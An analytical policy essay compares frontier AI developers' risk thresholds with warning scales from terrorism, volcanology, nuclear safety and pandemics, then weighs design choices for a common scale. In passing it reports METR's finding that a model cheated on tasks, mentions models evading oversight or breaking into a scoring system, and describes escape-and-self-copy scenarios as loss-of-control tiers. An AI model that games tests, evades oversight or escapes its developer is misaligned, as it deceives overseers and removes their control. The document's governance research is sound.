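For misalignment, Google reverses the burden of proof. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness (its ability to get around basic oversight and to work out the setting it is running in) when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google's framework therefore contains both rules. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on that model's safety documents, notes that Google could not rule out various thresholds in its summary. Readers need to know which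 rule applies to each threshold to judge how worried to be.

The choice of rule also affects a developer's incentive to test thoroughly. If a developer has to show the danger before it assigns a level, careless testing keeps the level low because weak tests find little. The same testing keeps the level high if the developer has to rule the danger out.

### How testers run and score the test

OpenAI says it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model plan and use tools). It adds fine-tuning if it intends to release the weights. Google says it seeks to use "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power. Neither framework specifies how many hours, attempts or dollars a test should involve, so two teams could follow the same framework and still get different scores. More computing power alone can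 raise a model's score on a cyber range.

Scores on the same benchmark can differ widely. For CyberGym, which is built from 1,507 real software flaws, Anterola and colleagues put the best public score on the full set at about 20 per cent. OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset of the tasks, using its own test harness. Because the model, tasks and tools all differ, an outsider cannot work out how much of the gap comes from the model. Anterola and colleagues therefore do not use OpenAI's figure in their own method.

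Even when the tests are identical, the scoring rule can change the result. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks, and its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours under the strictest rule for counting those attempts, 71 hours under another, and over 270 hours under the most lenient. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, the scoring rule alone would have determined whether the model crossed it.

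METR did not consider these results robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The figures are therefore good evidence that scoring matters, but not a reliable measure of how long a task the model can handle. No single scoring rule suits every purpose. An assessor who wants to know whether a model can do a week of honest engineering should count cheating as failure. For an assessor of cyber risk, a model that breaks into the scoring system may have demonstrated the ability being assessed.

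### When tests and people point in different directions

Many misuse thresholds concern what a person can do with a model's help, but most tests measure the model alone. OpenAI uses automated tests to check whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages in making a biological threat. A model can pass these tests and still be of little use to a beginner who makes practical mistakes, such as contaminating the samples.

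Researchers ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether AI models help people carry out tasks in a biology laboratory. One group had access to AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages correspond to four and five people.

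The trial gives no sign that the models helped novices finish, but it is too small to show that they didn't. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, an ordinary statistical test would not have distinguished the difference from chance. Measuring only completion also ignores partial progress, since someone who fails at the last step counts the same as someone who fails at the first. The models tested are now old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by October 2026.

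Developers had to grade models without waiting for such evidence. Axios notes that in July 2025, when the models in the trial were current, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological risk, its level for models that help novices. A developer that gave more weight to the trial than to written tests could have graded a similar model lower. But the trial does not prove OpenAI wrong, because OpenAI compares models with the tools available in 2021, and the internet group had newer ones.

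### One model under three frameworks

Take an invented model, Kestrel, with the following results:

- Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in 9 of 20 widely used business programs with ordinary defences.
- It fails against all ten hardened systems in the test when working alone. In one case it completes an exploit after a hint from an expert.
- Its developer estimates that a public release without safeguards would add $4 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, compared with a world without generative AI. Compared with a world where criminals can already use rival models, it would add $200 million.
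- The developer plans to sell it only to vetted customers.

An assessor using OpenAI's framework starts with the business programs, where Kestrel rates "High" because it has automated the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws. It is not "Critical" because it failed against every hardened system when working alone, though its near miss with the expert's hint might persuade OpenAI that it cannot rule "Critical" out. The damage estimates and the vetting do not affect the grade.

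Under Google's framework, Kestrel's results would probably reach the alert threshold and lead to a closer assessment. The assessor must then decide whether $4 billion a year is "severe". If Google meant hundreds of billions of dollars or more, as OpenAI does, Kestrel would fall far short of the critical cyber level. If it meant the $1 billion in California's law, Kestrel could reach that level, although Anterola and colleagues caution that the legal figure applies to a single incident, not a year's total. This example assumes that Google's assessor chooses the higher figure, so Kestrel reaches the alert threshold but not the critical level.

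Under Meta's version 1.1, the assessor asks whether Kestrel would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario. Meta counts other frontier models among existing tools, so the relevant estimate is $200 million. The assessor could reasonably decide that this is not significant uplift and grade Kestrel "Moderate". Even if Kestrel did uniquely enable a scenario, the vetting might still keep it below "Critical".

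| Framework | Deciding evidence | Kestrel's grade | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploits 9 of 20 programs unaided | High | Treating the near miss as a reason not to rule out "Critical" |
| Google | Adds $4 billion a year in damage | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Counting $1 billion as severe |
| Meta (version 1.1) | Adds $200 million beyond rival models | Moderate | Comparing it with a world without generative AI |

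Google's grade for Kestrel differs from OpenAI's because Google requires an estimate of harm. Meta's differs from both because Meta considers what rivals have already released. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so it would not grade Kestrel.

### What shared wording could fix

Developers could remove two of the six causes by agreeing on whether a level refers to a capability or an outcome, and whether to assign it before or after safeguards. In a report on managing cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus among its members on the core cyber thresholds. Anterola and colleagues also think agreement is feasible around OpenAI's "High" and Google's single level, but not yet for "Critical", because neither Google nor Anthropic has a matching level.

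Agreeing on wording would only partly resolve differences over the baseline and the burden of proof. Developers could all adopt the tools of 2021 as their baseline, but someone would still have to measure what people could achieve with those tools. They could also agree to assign a level whenever they cannot rule it out, but they would then need a common standard for how much testing is enough to rule it out.

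Comparing elicitation and human uplift across developers depends mostly on shared testing. A written rule could settle whether a cheat counts as a failure, but testers would still have to find the cheats, use comparable tools and make a comparable effort. They would also need larger trials with current models to learn how test scores relate to what people can do with a model's help.

Ayobami wants regulators to replace phrases such as "significant uplift" with lists of tasks that a model at each level can perform. A model would also reach a level if it could perform an unlisted task of equal complexity or consequence. This would make the definitions much more concrete, though assessors could still disagree about which unlisted tasks qualify. They could also disagree about whether a model can perform a task if one team tests it for longer or with better tools than another.

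## What have warning scales in other fields shown?

Governments and international bodies have run shared warning scales for decades, and reviewers have assessed how well several of them worked. The first four scales in the table warn people of a danger, and the last two set precautions for people who work with something dangerous.

| Scale | What it grades | Who sets the level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
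| US terrorism colours, 2002–2011 | Risk of an attack | Secretary of Homeland Security (at first the Attorney General) | Federal agencies carry out their own plans for that colour; states and companies choose |
| US volcano alerts, since 2006 | Activity and hazard at a volcano | Scientists at the local observatory | Calls and bulletins to officials, who decide what to do |
| International Nuclear Event Scale | Severity of an event that has happened | The country where it happened | Nothing automatic |
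| World Health Organization (WHO) pandemic phases, 2009 | Spread of a new influenza virus | WHO's Director-General | Recommended actions for each phase |
| Laboratory biosafety levels | Precautions needed for particular work | The laboratory, following national guidance | Set practices, equipment and building features |
| US Department of Energy hazard categories | Harm from an uncontrolled release of radioactive material | The facility's operator, with the department's approval | A safety analysis that the department must approve |

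### The terrorism scale that stuck

The American terrorism scale ran from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors, lists what officials weighed before changing the colour: whether information about a threat was credible and corroborated, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how grave an attack would be. The officials had no documented procedure for using these factors to choose a colour, and they told the auditors that the process was subjective by nature.

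GAO asked federal agencies and states about three code-orange alerts between March 2003 and January 2004. Many had learned from the news that the alert level had been raised. They generally received no specific information about the threat, which made it hard to decide what to protect. Most federal agencies said they added little because they always kept security high, while the states' responses varied. Among agencies that reported costs, the average extra cost ranged from about $190 to $3.7 million a day.

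Officials issued some of the more useful warnings outside the scale. When they returned the country to yellow in January 2004, they asked chemical and nuclear plants, transit systems and certain cities to maintain heightened security, but did not assign them a separate level.

Associated Press (2009) reported that the US terror alert level had not changed since 2006. Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines in November 2010. An official who lowered the level would have been blamed if an attack followed, which may be why nobody did. A task force reviewing the scale in 2009 found indifference to it at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* reports that some members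 wanted to abolish the colours and that all of them wanted reforms if the colours stayed. According to an extract from the task force's report in Security Debrief, seven years after the launch the department still needed criteria for changing the level, a protocol for applying them to new information, and staff to manage an alert.

In April 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Each alert describes a particular threat, lists precautions and who should take them, and expires on a stated date unless the Secretary extends it. The system has two grades, "elevated" and "imminent", and no permanent national level that could be left unchanged.

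The US Department of Homeland Security set the bar for a terrorism alert so high that it had never issued one by December 2015, when it added a "bulletin" for real but less specific threats. Until then, officials had warned people without issuing alerts. *National Terrorism Threat Level* (Zuckerman, 2012) records that in September 2012 the FBI and the department told religious organisations that unrest in Egypt and Libya might lead to violence. OpenAI's wording "cannot rule out Critical" was similarly improvised.

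### One volcano scale for five observatories

In December 1989 a Boeing 747 flew into ash from Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska, and lost power in all four engines. The crew restarted them about a kilometre above the nearby peaks. According to *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018), the head of the new Alaska Volcano Observatory then proposed a simple four-colour code for airlines. At a staff meeting, specialists in earthquakes, mudflows and ash enlarged it to a six-by-six matrix to satisfy everyone, but the observatory afterwards went back to four colours.

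That code became an international standard for aviation. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the world association of volcano observatories (WOVO), says that no other volcano scale has become one, because volcanoes, monitoring equipment and the needs of local people differ too much. The aviation code is easier to standardise because it covers one hazard, ash, for one group of users, who cross many countries' airspace and need the same information in each.

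The US Geological Survey went further in 2006, replacing the local schemes at its five observatories with the aviation colours and a matching scale for people on the ground: Normal, Advisory, Watch and Warning. Carina Fearnley studied the change in her doctoral thesis, *Standardising the USGS Volcano Alert Level System*, and she and Beaven later drew on 93 interviews conducted from 2007 to 2009 with scientists and users. Much of the pressure to standardise came from outside volcanology, including from the spread of the aviation code and the reform of American emergency planning after the 2001 attacks.

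The interviewees valued the common scale as an alert that people across the country could recognise. When the level changed, busy officials knew to read the latest report or telephone the observatory. The level alone did not give them enough information to decide whether to evacuate a town, so for that they relied on phone calls, meetings and plans they had drawn up with the scientists beforehand.

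Standardisation also produced a level with two meanings. Orange, or Watch, can mean that a volcano is restless and may soon erupt, or that it is already erupting without much danger. A pilot who knew the code from Alaska saw that Kilauea in Hawaii was at orange and expected a diversion or an ash warning, but he received neither and landed normally. Kilauea was erupting with so little ash that the authorities had closed only the low airspace nearby. It erupted so constantly that it stayed at orange, and some users worried that people would start to ignore the alert.

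The common levels also left out hazards that can occur without an eruption, such as volcanic gas and some mudflows. Several observatories built separate warning systems for these, so some local variation returned alongside the national scale. Fearnley and Beaven recommend putting effort into dialogue between scientists and users instead of further standardisation. Their interviews are good evidence of how people used the levels, but they can't show whether warnings became more accurate after 2006.

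ISO 22324, an international standard for colour-coded alerts, assigns red to danger, yellow to caution and green to safety, but leaves each authority to judge how dangerous a situation is. Two observatories could therefore both follow the standard and give the same volcano different colours.

The accuracy of volcano alert levels seems to depend more on monitoring instruments than on the scale. Fearnley and Beaven cite a worldwide tally of 194 eruptions from 1990 to 2013, in which the alert level reflected the hazard before 19 per cent of all eruptions and about 30 per cent of the larger ones. In nearly four cases out of five, scientists either never raised the level or raised it only after the eruption had begun. They raised it at least part of the way before 14 per cent of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and before 43 per cent at those with three or four seismometers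 along with GPS and gas measurements. The comparison is rough, since many of the eruptions were small ones at open vents, which give little warning whatever equipment is used.

The volcanologist Papale would abolish the levels and have scientists publish probabilities, leaving decisions to the authorities, so that no scientist has to consider an evacuation when choosing a colour. Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists cannot in practice separate providing information from decision-making, because they need to know what officials are deciding in order to give them useful information.

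### Fukushima moves from Level 5 to Level 7

*Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011) reports that experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed the nuclear event scale in 1989. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Japan's regulator had to change its rating of Fukushima Daiichi by two levels, even though rating a past event should be easier than forecasting one.

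On 18 March 2011, a week after the earthquake and tsunami, the regulator provisionally rated the reactor accidents Level 5. Dalton (2011), in *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, reports that the regulator rated the loss of cooling in unit 4's fuel pool separately, at Level 3. While those ratings stood, *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, argued for Level 6, citing the explosions, the contamination of land and sea, and the scale of the emergency measures.

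The regulator raised the Fukushima accident to Level 7 on 12 April, the same level as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Many people took this to mean that the crisis was getting worse, but the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) explained that nothing had changed at the plant in those days and that radiation around it was gradually falling. The regulator had new data on how much radioactive material had escaped, according to Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011). It had also started treating units 1, 2 and 3 as a single event, having previously rated each at Level 5, as NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7* reports.

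Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated Level 7, although Japan's industry ministry put Fukushima's release at about 10 per cent of Chernobyl's when it announced the new rating in METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). A tenfold difference would normally mean a different level elsewhere on the scale, but Level 7 has no upper limit, so it includes both accidents. OpenAI's "Critical" level also has no upper limit.

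Nobody outside Japan could correct the rating. IAEA (2011) confirmed receiving the provisional Level 7, but the agency's job at that time was only to pass such information on. Denis Flory, a senior IAEA official, explained in NucNet's *INES Did Not Play Its Part in Fukushima-Daiichi Communications* that member states gave the agency a mandate in September 2011 to analyse accidents and give a prognosis. The agency published guidelines on communicating the ratings, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, in 2014.

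Consistency remained a problem even within one country. When Japan moved to rate an August 2013 leak of contaminated water at Fukushima, the IAEA suggested that the authorities explain why they wanted to rate this leak after leaving similar ones unrated.

### A pandemic scale that ignored severity

WHO's 2009 pandemic scale had six phases, and the later ones depended on where a new influenza virus was spreading. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, also required outbreaks in a second region. According to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*, WHO declared an international health emergency over the H1N1 virus on 25 April 2009. It moved to phase 6 on 11 June.

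WHO's pandemic phases did not measure severity, so H1N1 received the highest alert even though it was usually mild and most people who caught it did not need hospital treatment. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a review committee chaired by the physician Harvey Fineberg, traces the problem partly to earlier planning for H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, so planners could assume that a pandemic would be deadly.

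WHO then made the confusion worse. One of its web pages described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, although the official definition covered only spread. WHO changed some of its pages to match the definition without announcing it, and critics suspected that it had lowered the threshold for declaring a pandemic. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so the declaration had financial consequences. WHO also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret to protect them from pressure, and Fineberg's committee thought this made people more suspicious. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance.

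The committee called the phases "needlessly complex" because there were more phases than different responses. A phase that prompts no new action can help with planning but is of no use during an emergency. The committee also wanted a proper measure of severity, though it accepted that one would be hard to put into practice.

In 2013 WHO adopted a simpler scheme with four phases. The phases still described the global situation, but WHO no longer expected every country to respond to them in the same way, and advised countries to base their measures on their own assessments of local risk.

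### Scales that prescribe precautions

AI policy has borrowed from scales that specialists use to decide how to handle a danger. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, and a US proposal for AI hazard levels also bases precautions on the assigned level.

Biosafety has four levels. At level 1, students can work with harmless microbes on an open bench. Level 4, for germs such as Ebola, requires sealed suits or cabinets. Biologists also sort germs into four risk groups by how dangerous they are. The two scales are separate because the precautions depend on the work as well as the germ. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised level 2 for routine tests on patients' samples and level 3 for growing the virus.

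People confuse the risk groups for germs with the safety levels for laboratories, partly because both scales run from 1 to 4. In its 2020 laboratory manual, WHO warned against assuming that a germ in risk group 3 always needs a level 3 laboratory, and instead based precautions on an assessment of the particular work. AI developers could avoid the same mistake by giving a model's capability and its required safeguards different names, as Anthropic has done.

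A level's precautions do not protect people if someone assigns material to the wrong level. In June 2014, CDC staff in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria in a biosafety level 3 laboratory, believed they were dead, and passed them to colleagues at level 2, who worked without protection against live anthrax. Some of the bacteria might have survived, so dozens of workers may have been exposed, though none fell ill. OpenAI made a comparable error when it underestimated its model before the Hugging Face break-in.

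The US Department of Energy grades its nuclear facilities by arithmetic. Category 1 is the most dangerous, with possible serious consequences beyond the site. Category 2 covers serious consequences across the site, and category 3 covers those close to the material. The operator divides the quantity of each radioactive substance by a threshold for that substance and adds up the results:

S = q₁/T₁ + q₂/T₂ + …

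Here q is the quantity present and T is the threshold. If S reaches 1 using the category 3 thresholds, the facility belongs in at least that category. The department's 1992 standard set the category 3 threshold for plutonium-239 at 8.4 grams. A laboratory with 4.2 grams would score 0.5. If it also held 60 per cent of the threshold quantity of another substance, its total would be 1.1, which would put it in category 3. The operator may not lower the category by citing filters or alarms that could fail, but accounts for them later in the safety analysis.

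The grade is easy to check because two inspectors with the same inventory should reach the same total. The thresholds still involve judgement about how material would escape and how it would harm people. In 2011 the department's nuclear weapons agency adopted newer estimates of radiation doses, and the plutonium threshold rose to 38.6 grams, so a laboratory with 20 grams could drop out of category 3 without removing any.

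AI has no equivalent of the inventory. A developer can measure the computing power used to train a model, but this only roughly indicates what the model can do, and two abilities that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. It is easier to copy the order of the department's steps, which is to grade the hazard without safeguards and then demand evidence that the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI and Google now try to do much the same.

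### What AI can borrow

Developers could copy the 2011 terrorism alerts fairly directly. A level could come with a description of the threat, the precautions expected of users, and a date when it expires unless the developer renews it. An expiry date suits AI because better tools can make old test results out of date. If the developer then raised the level, it could say whether the model had changed or only the evidence had, which would avoid the confusion of April 2011.

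Assessors would also have to decide what unit to grade, as Japan's regulator did when it combined three reactors into one event. Ten copies of a model that share their findings may manage an attack that one copy could not. If companies chose different units, their levels would not be comparable even with identical thresholds.

The success of the aviation colours suggests starting with a narrow scale. A shared cyber level for companies deciding who may use a model would cover one hazard and serve a fairly definite group, as the software vulnerability score CVSS does for individual flaws. A single level for all the dangers of AI, addressed to everyone, would be closer to the terrorism colours.

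The independence of volcano observatories is much harder to copy. Society for Risk Analysis' *The potential economic impact of volcano alerts* describes a study suggesting that a prolonged raised alert lowers house prices, but the observatory does not bear that loss. An AI developer that grades its own model "Critical" may have to delay a product while a rival sells one. This gives it a reason to grade low, although a frightening label can also help it advertise the model as powerful.

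Volcanologists can also check their levels against past eruptions. They learned from the tally of 194 eruptions that most alerts came too late. Assessors of AI have no comparable record of catastrophes. If a "Critical" model does no great harm, the level may have been too high, the safeguards may have worked, or the attackers may not have tried. The officials behind the terrorism scale faced the same difficulty, since a warning that deters an attack looks like a false alarm. Studies of rater agreement could show whether separate teams give a model the same level, but teams that agree could still all be wrong about the danger.

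## What choices must the designer of a common scale make?

To write one scale for every frontier model, a government body or the developers acting together would have to decide what the scale grades, how many levels it has, what each level requires of a developer, and when and on what evidence assessors assign a level. Some of these choices limit others. For example, each level can be ten times worse than the last only if assessors measure a quantity that it makes sense to multiply.

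### Capability or expected harm

Testers can check a capability level without knowing who will use the model, but capability is only a proxy for danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts capability thresholds with the limits on harm that regulators set in older industries. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers rarely base their thresholds on such a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Amazon 0 per cent on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers, because its phrase "severe public safety risks" specifies neither a probability nor an amount of harm.

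*Risk Tiers* argues for grading expected harm instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo in June 2025, after bringing together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Caputo and colleagues argue that the public can learn from an estimate of expected harm how much risk a system poses, whereas a capability test shows only that a dangerous ability exists. The estimate also shows whether a safeguard lowers the chance of harm or its severity. If all developers used the same unit, a government could see how much each system adds to the total risk.

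To make such an estimate, assessors need a risk model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into tracing the routes by which a hazard could lead to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each route. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is well suited to risk modelling. Past attacks provide a baseline, victims already report many incidents, and small harms will probably appear before large ones because weak systems are breached first.

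For loss of control, the possible outcomes vary so much that a number would mean little. Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios for risks like this, with the full scenario marking the top tier and partial versions marking lower ones. For example, the top tier might be a model that escapes its developer and keeps itself running for months, and a lower tier a model that copies itself to an outside server but is easy to shut down. They would use capabilities to define tiers only where scenarios don't work either. This order of preference uses the best method available for each risk, but it makes risks harder to compare, because a tier based on a scenario may be more or less dangerous than the same tier based on a number.

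Koessler and colleagues also want limits on risk, but they doubt that anyone can estimate AI risk well enough to base decisions on those estimates alone. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting a risk threshold, using it to help choose a capability threshold, and then relying mainly on the capability threshold.

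Say a regulator decides that releasing a model may add no more than $1 billion a year to losses from cybercrime. Analysts conclude that a model would exceed this limit once it could break into 50 per cent of a standard set of test networks without help. They set the capability threshold at 40 per cent to leave a margin for error. Testers can then grade a new model by running it on the networks, without estimating the losses again. The analysts have to repeat their work when changes in criminals or defences make the threshold out of date.

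The two proposals differ less than they appear to, and Jonas Schuett co-wrote both. Caputo and colleagues expect capability tests to remain the starting point, and Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates more weight as the estimates improve. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence in its members' frameworks. A model first crosses an "enabling capability threshold", which prompts closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The developer then applies a second threshold to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

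The approach of Koessler and colleagues helps in comparing developers today because two teams can repeat a test more easily than they can agree on how criminals will behave. The designer still needs estimates of expected harm to decide where the levels should fall. Without them, there is no reason to think that "High" for biology and "High" for cybersecurity are about equally dangerous.

### Two ways to expect ten deaths

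Suppose that, in the year after release, model A has a 1 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people, and model B has a 10 per cent chance of enabling one that kills 100. The expected harm is ten deaths in both cases, so a scale based only on expected harm puts A and B in the same tier.

Measuring risk by expected deaths treats every death as equally important. A safeguard that halves the chance of an attack prevents five expected deaths whether it is applied to model A or model B, so a developer with money for only one such safeguard would have no reason to favour either model.

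Some regulators give large disasters extra weight. Koessler and colleagues cite the limit for the Dutch nuclear industry, which allows an accident with 10 × N deaths a yearly probability of

10⁻⁵ / N²

For 100 deaths, N is 10 and the limit is one in 10 million. For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is one in a billion. Ten times as many deaths make the limit a hundred times stricter. The drawback is that the rule allows ten times as many expected deaths from the smaller accident as from the larger one.

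Models A and B both exceed the Dutch limits by a factor of at least a million, so the designer of an AI scale might copy the shape of the rule but not its numbers. One way is to give each model a score:

score = P × Dᵃ

P is the probability of the attack, D is the number of deaths, and the exponent a determines how much extra weight large disasters get. If a is 1, the score is the expected number of deaths. If a is 2, the score follows the Dutch rule.

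| Rule | Model A: 1% chance of 1,000 deaths | Model B: 10% chance of 100 deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths (a = 1) | 10 | 10 | Same tier |
| Dutch weighting (a = 2) | 10,000 | 1,000 | A is one tier higher if tiers are tenfold |
| Expected deaths, counting only attacks that kill at least 500 | 10 | 0 | B is not on the scale |

The last rule resembles current practice, in which an attack that kills 100 people is catastrophic under California's law but does not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The designer could also use a matrix of likelihood and severity, as Caputo and colleagues suggest, and decide separately how acceptable each combination is.

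A practical reason to put A higher is that errors in its estimate would take longer to find. If developers released ten models like B every year, people would expect about one attack a year and would soon learn whether the estimates were right. With ten models like A a year, they would expect one attack in ten years, and it would kill 1,000 people before anyone could correct the estimate. The choice of exponent is still a moral judgement, so the designer should state it openly. Publishing the probability and number of deaths beside the level would let readers who disagree apply their own weighting.

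### One overall level or one for each risk

A single overall level is easy to remember and to write into law, but a user can't tell from it what to guard against. A hospital and a software company might need different precautions for two models that are both rated "High".

The designer of an overall level also has to choose how to combine the risks. Suppose one model carries both risks above, the first through biology and the second through cyberattacks. A level based on the worst single risk would reflect ten expected deaths, while one based on the total would reflect 20, which could put the model in a higher tier. Adding works only with a common unit such as expected deaths, because the abilities themselves, such as designing a virus and breaking into a bank, can't be added together.

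US regulators faced this choice with rocket launches. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators used to apply a separate risk limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. However, a launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and almost no other risk would have failed under the old rule and could pass under the new one. Separate limits have the opposite weakness, because an AI model can stay just below each one while its total risk is high.

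A separate level for each risk seems better for AI at present, because evidence and safeguards differ so much between risks. The designer must then decide which risks to include. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that only a minority of frameworks address dangers such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues warn that capability levels are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, because a test of a model's performance may not reveal those risks.

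### How many steps, and how far apart

A scale with two levels has only one threshold for assessors to dispute, but it gives the same grade to a model just over the threshold and a model far beyond it. Extra levels separate these models and give earlier warning. The WHO's experience with pandemic phases suggests that extra levels are worth having only if people would respond differently to each one.

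Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these two thresholds, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Each of the three resulting levels has its own duty. Caputo and colleagues illustrate their approach with four tiers, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", but say the number of tiers and the cut-offs should depend on society's tolerance for risk.

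If every level is a fixed multiple of the last, readers know how much worse one is than another. The designer can also add levels at the top by the same rule, which would avoid an open-ended "Critical" level. But the steps have to be wider than the likely error. Suppose assessors estimate 30 expected deaths and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The true figure could be from three to 300, which covers three levels on a tenfold scale that starts at one. A hundredfold scale would reduce this to two levels, but it would also hide large differences between models.

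Capability has no natural unit that could be multiplied to set the levels of a scale. For cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues instead start a new level where models gain a new kind of ability, such as finding flaws without human help. These levels are easier to recognise, but the increase in danger from one to the next may be uneven.

Assessors also need a rule for models near the boundary between two tiers. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers, which would place these models in the higher tier. The buffers would be wider where measurements are less certain and where the tier is more dangerous.

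### A fixed or a moving baseline

The designer must choose between a fixed baseline, which keeps a level's meaning constant, and a moving one, which allows risk creep. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

Moving baselines work better in some industries than in others. European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard tightens as transport becomes safer. A similar standard for AI can loosen when a developer releases a dangerous system, because later systems are then compared with a more dangerous baseline.

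*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes a three-step scale with a baseline of this kind. It sorts models with downloadable weights by whether they are above, level with or well below the best closed models, and asks for only light measures for the last group. This directs scrutiny to the releases that add most to what is already available. However, a model could fall into the lowest group just because closed models had improved. An open model as capable as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as "High" in February 2026, might rank well below the frontier by November. Its weights would still give criminals the same abilities as before, and they could remove any safeguards.

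A developer may also compare its model with a competitor's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks allow this in some form. It points out that a company can rarely verify what a rival's model can do or how well its safeguards work. Even if it could, matching a rival's weak safeguards might raise the total risk, since some harms grow with the number of users and people can combine models with different strengths.

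The designer could use a fixed baseline for the level and publish the increase over current tools as a separate figure. The level would then stay comparable over time, and a developer could still argue that its model adds little to what criminals already have. This takes extra work, which grows as assessors try to reconstruct what people could do with tools they no longer use. Koessler and colleagues add that any increase should be stated in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

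### Required actions or information only

An assessor has less reason to distort a warning level that has no automatic consequences, and can change it quickly when new evidence appears. But a developer can ignore a level that requires no action. Tying levels to actions settles the response before a company has a finished model and a launch date, which Koessler and colleagues see as a protection against motivated reasoning. But it also gives the company more to gain from a low level.

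Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to attach actions to tiers. A regulator can require particular safeguards for each tier, or it can set a limit on risk and let developers choose how to meet it. Under the second approach, a developer might compare a $500,000 filter that cuts successful misuse by 10 per cent with stricter customer vetting, and choose whichever reduces risk more cheaply. Setting a limit encourages better safeguards, but somebody has to measure how well they work. Fixed requirements are easier to check and may suit measures worth having at almost any cost, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

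Crossing a threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission further tests, without blocking the release. Koessler and colleagues suggest these duties for risk thresholds because risk estimates are too uncertain to base a release decision on. A common scale could start with duties like these and add stricter ones once assessors had shown they could grade models consistently.

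### When to grade, and whether a level can fall

If assessors grade a model only before its public release, they miss dangers during training and internal use. Caputo and colleagues would assign a provisional tier before training begins, based on the planned computing power, data and design. Assessors would check the tier at intervals during training, test the finished base model, and test again after the later training that adds refusals and other behaviour. The provisional tier would be rough, but the developer could use it to decide how well to protect the weights from the start.

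Caputo and colleagues would also regrade a released model if circumstances changed. A new jailbreak could make its safeguards less effective, and better tools could reveal abilities that the first testers missed. Since retesting every old model would be expensive, they suggest grouping similar models and testing a representative, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well this would work. If a model's weights can be downloaded, raising its level after release may be too late, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Assessors would need to allow for future improvements when they first grade such a model.

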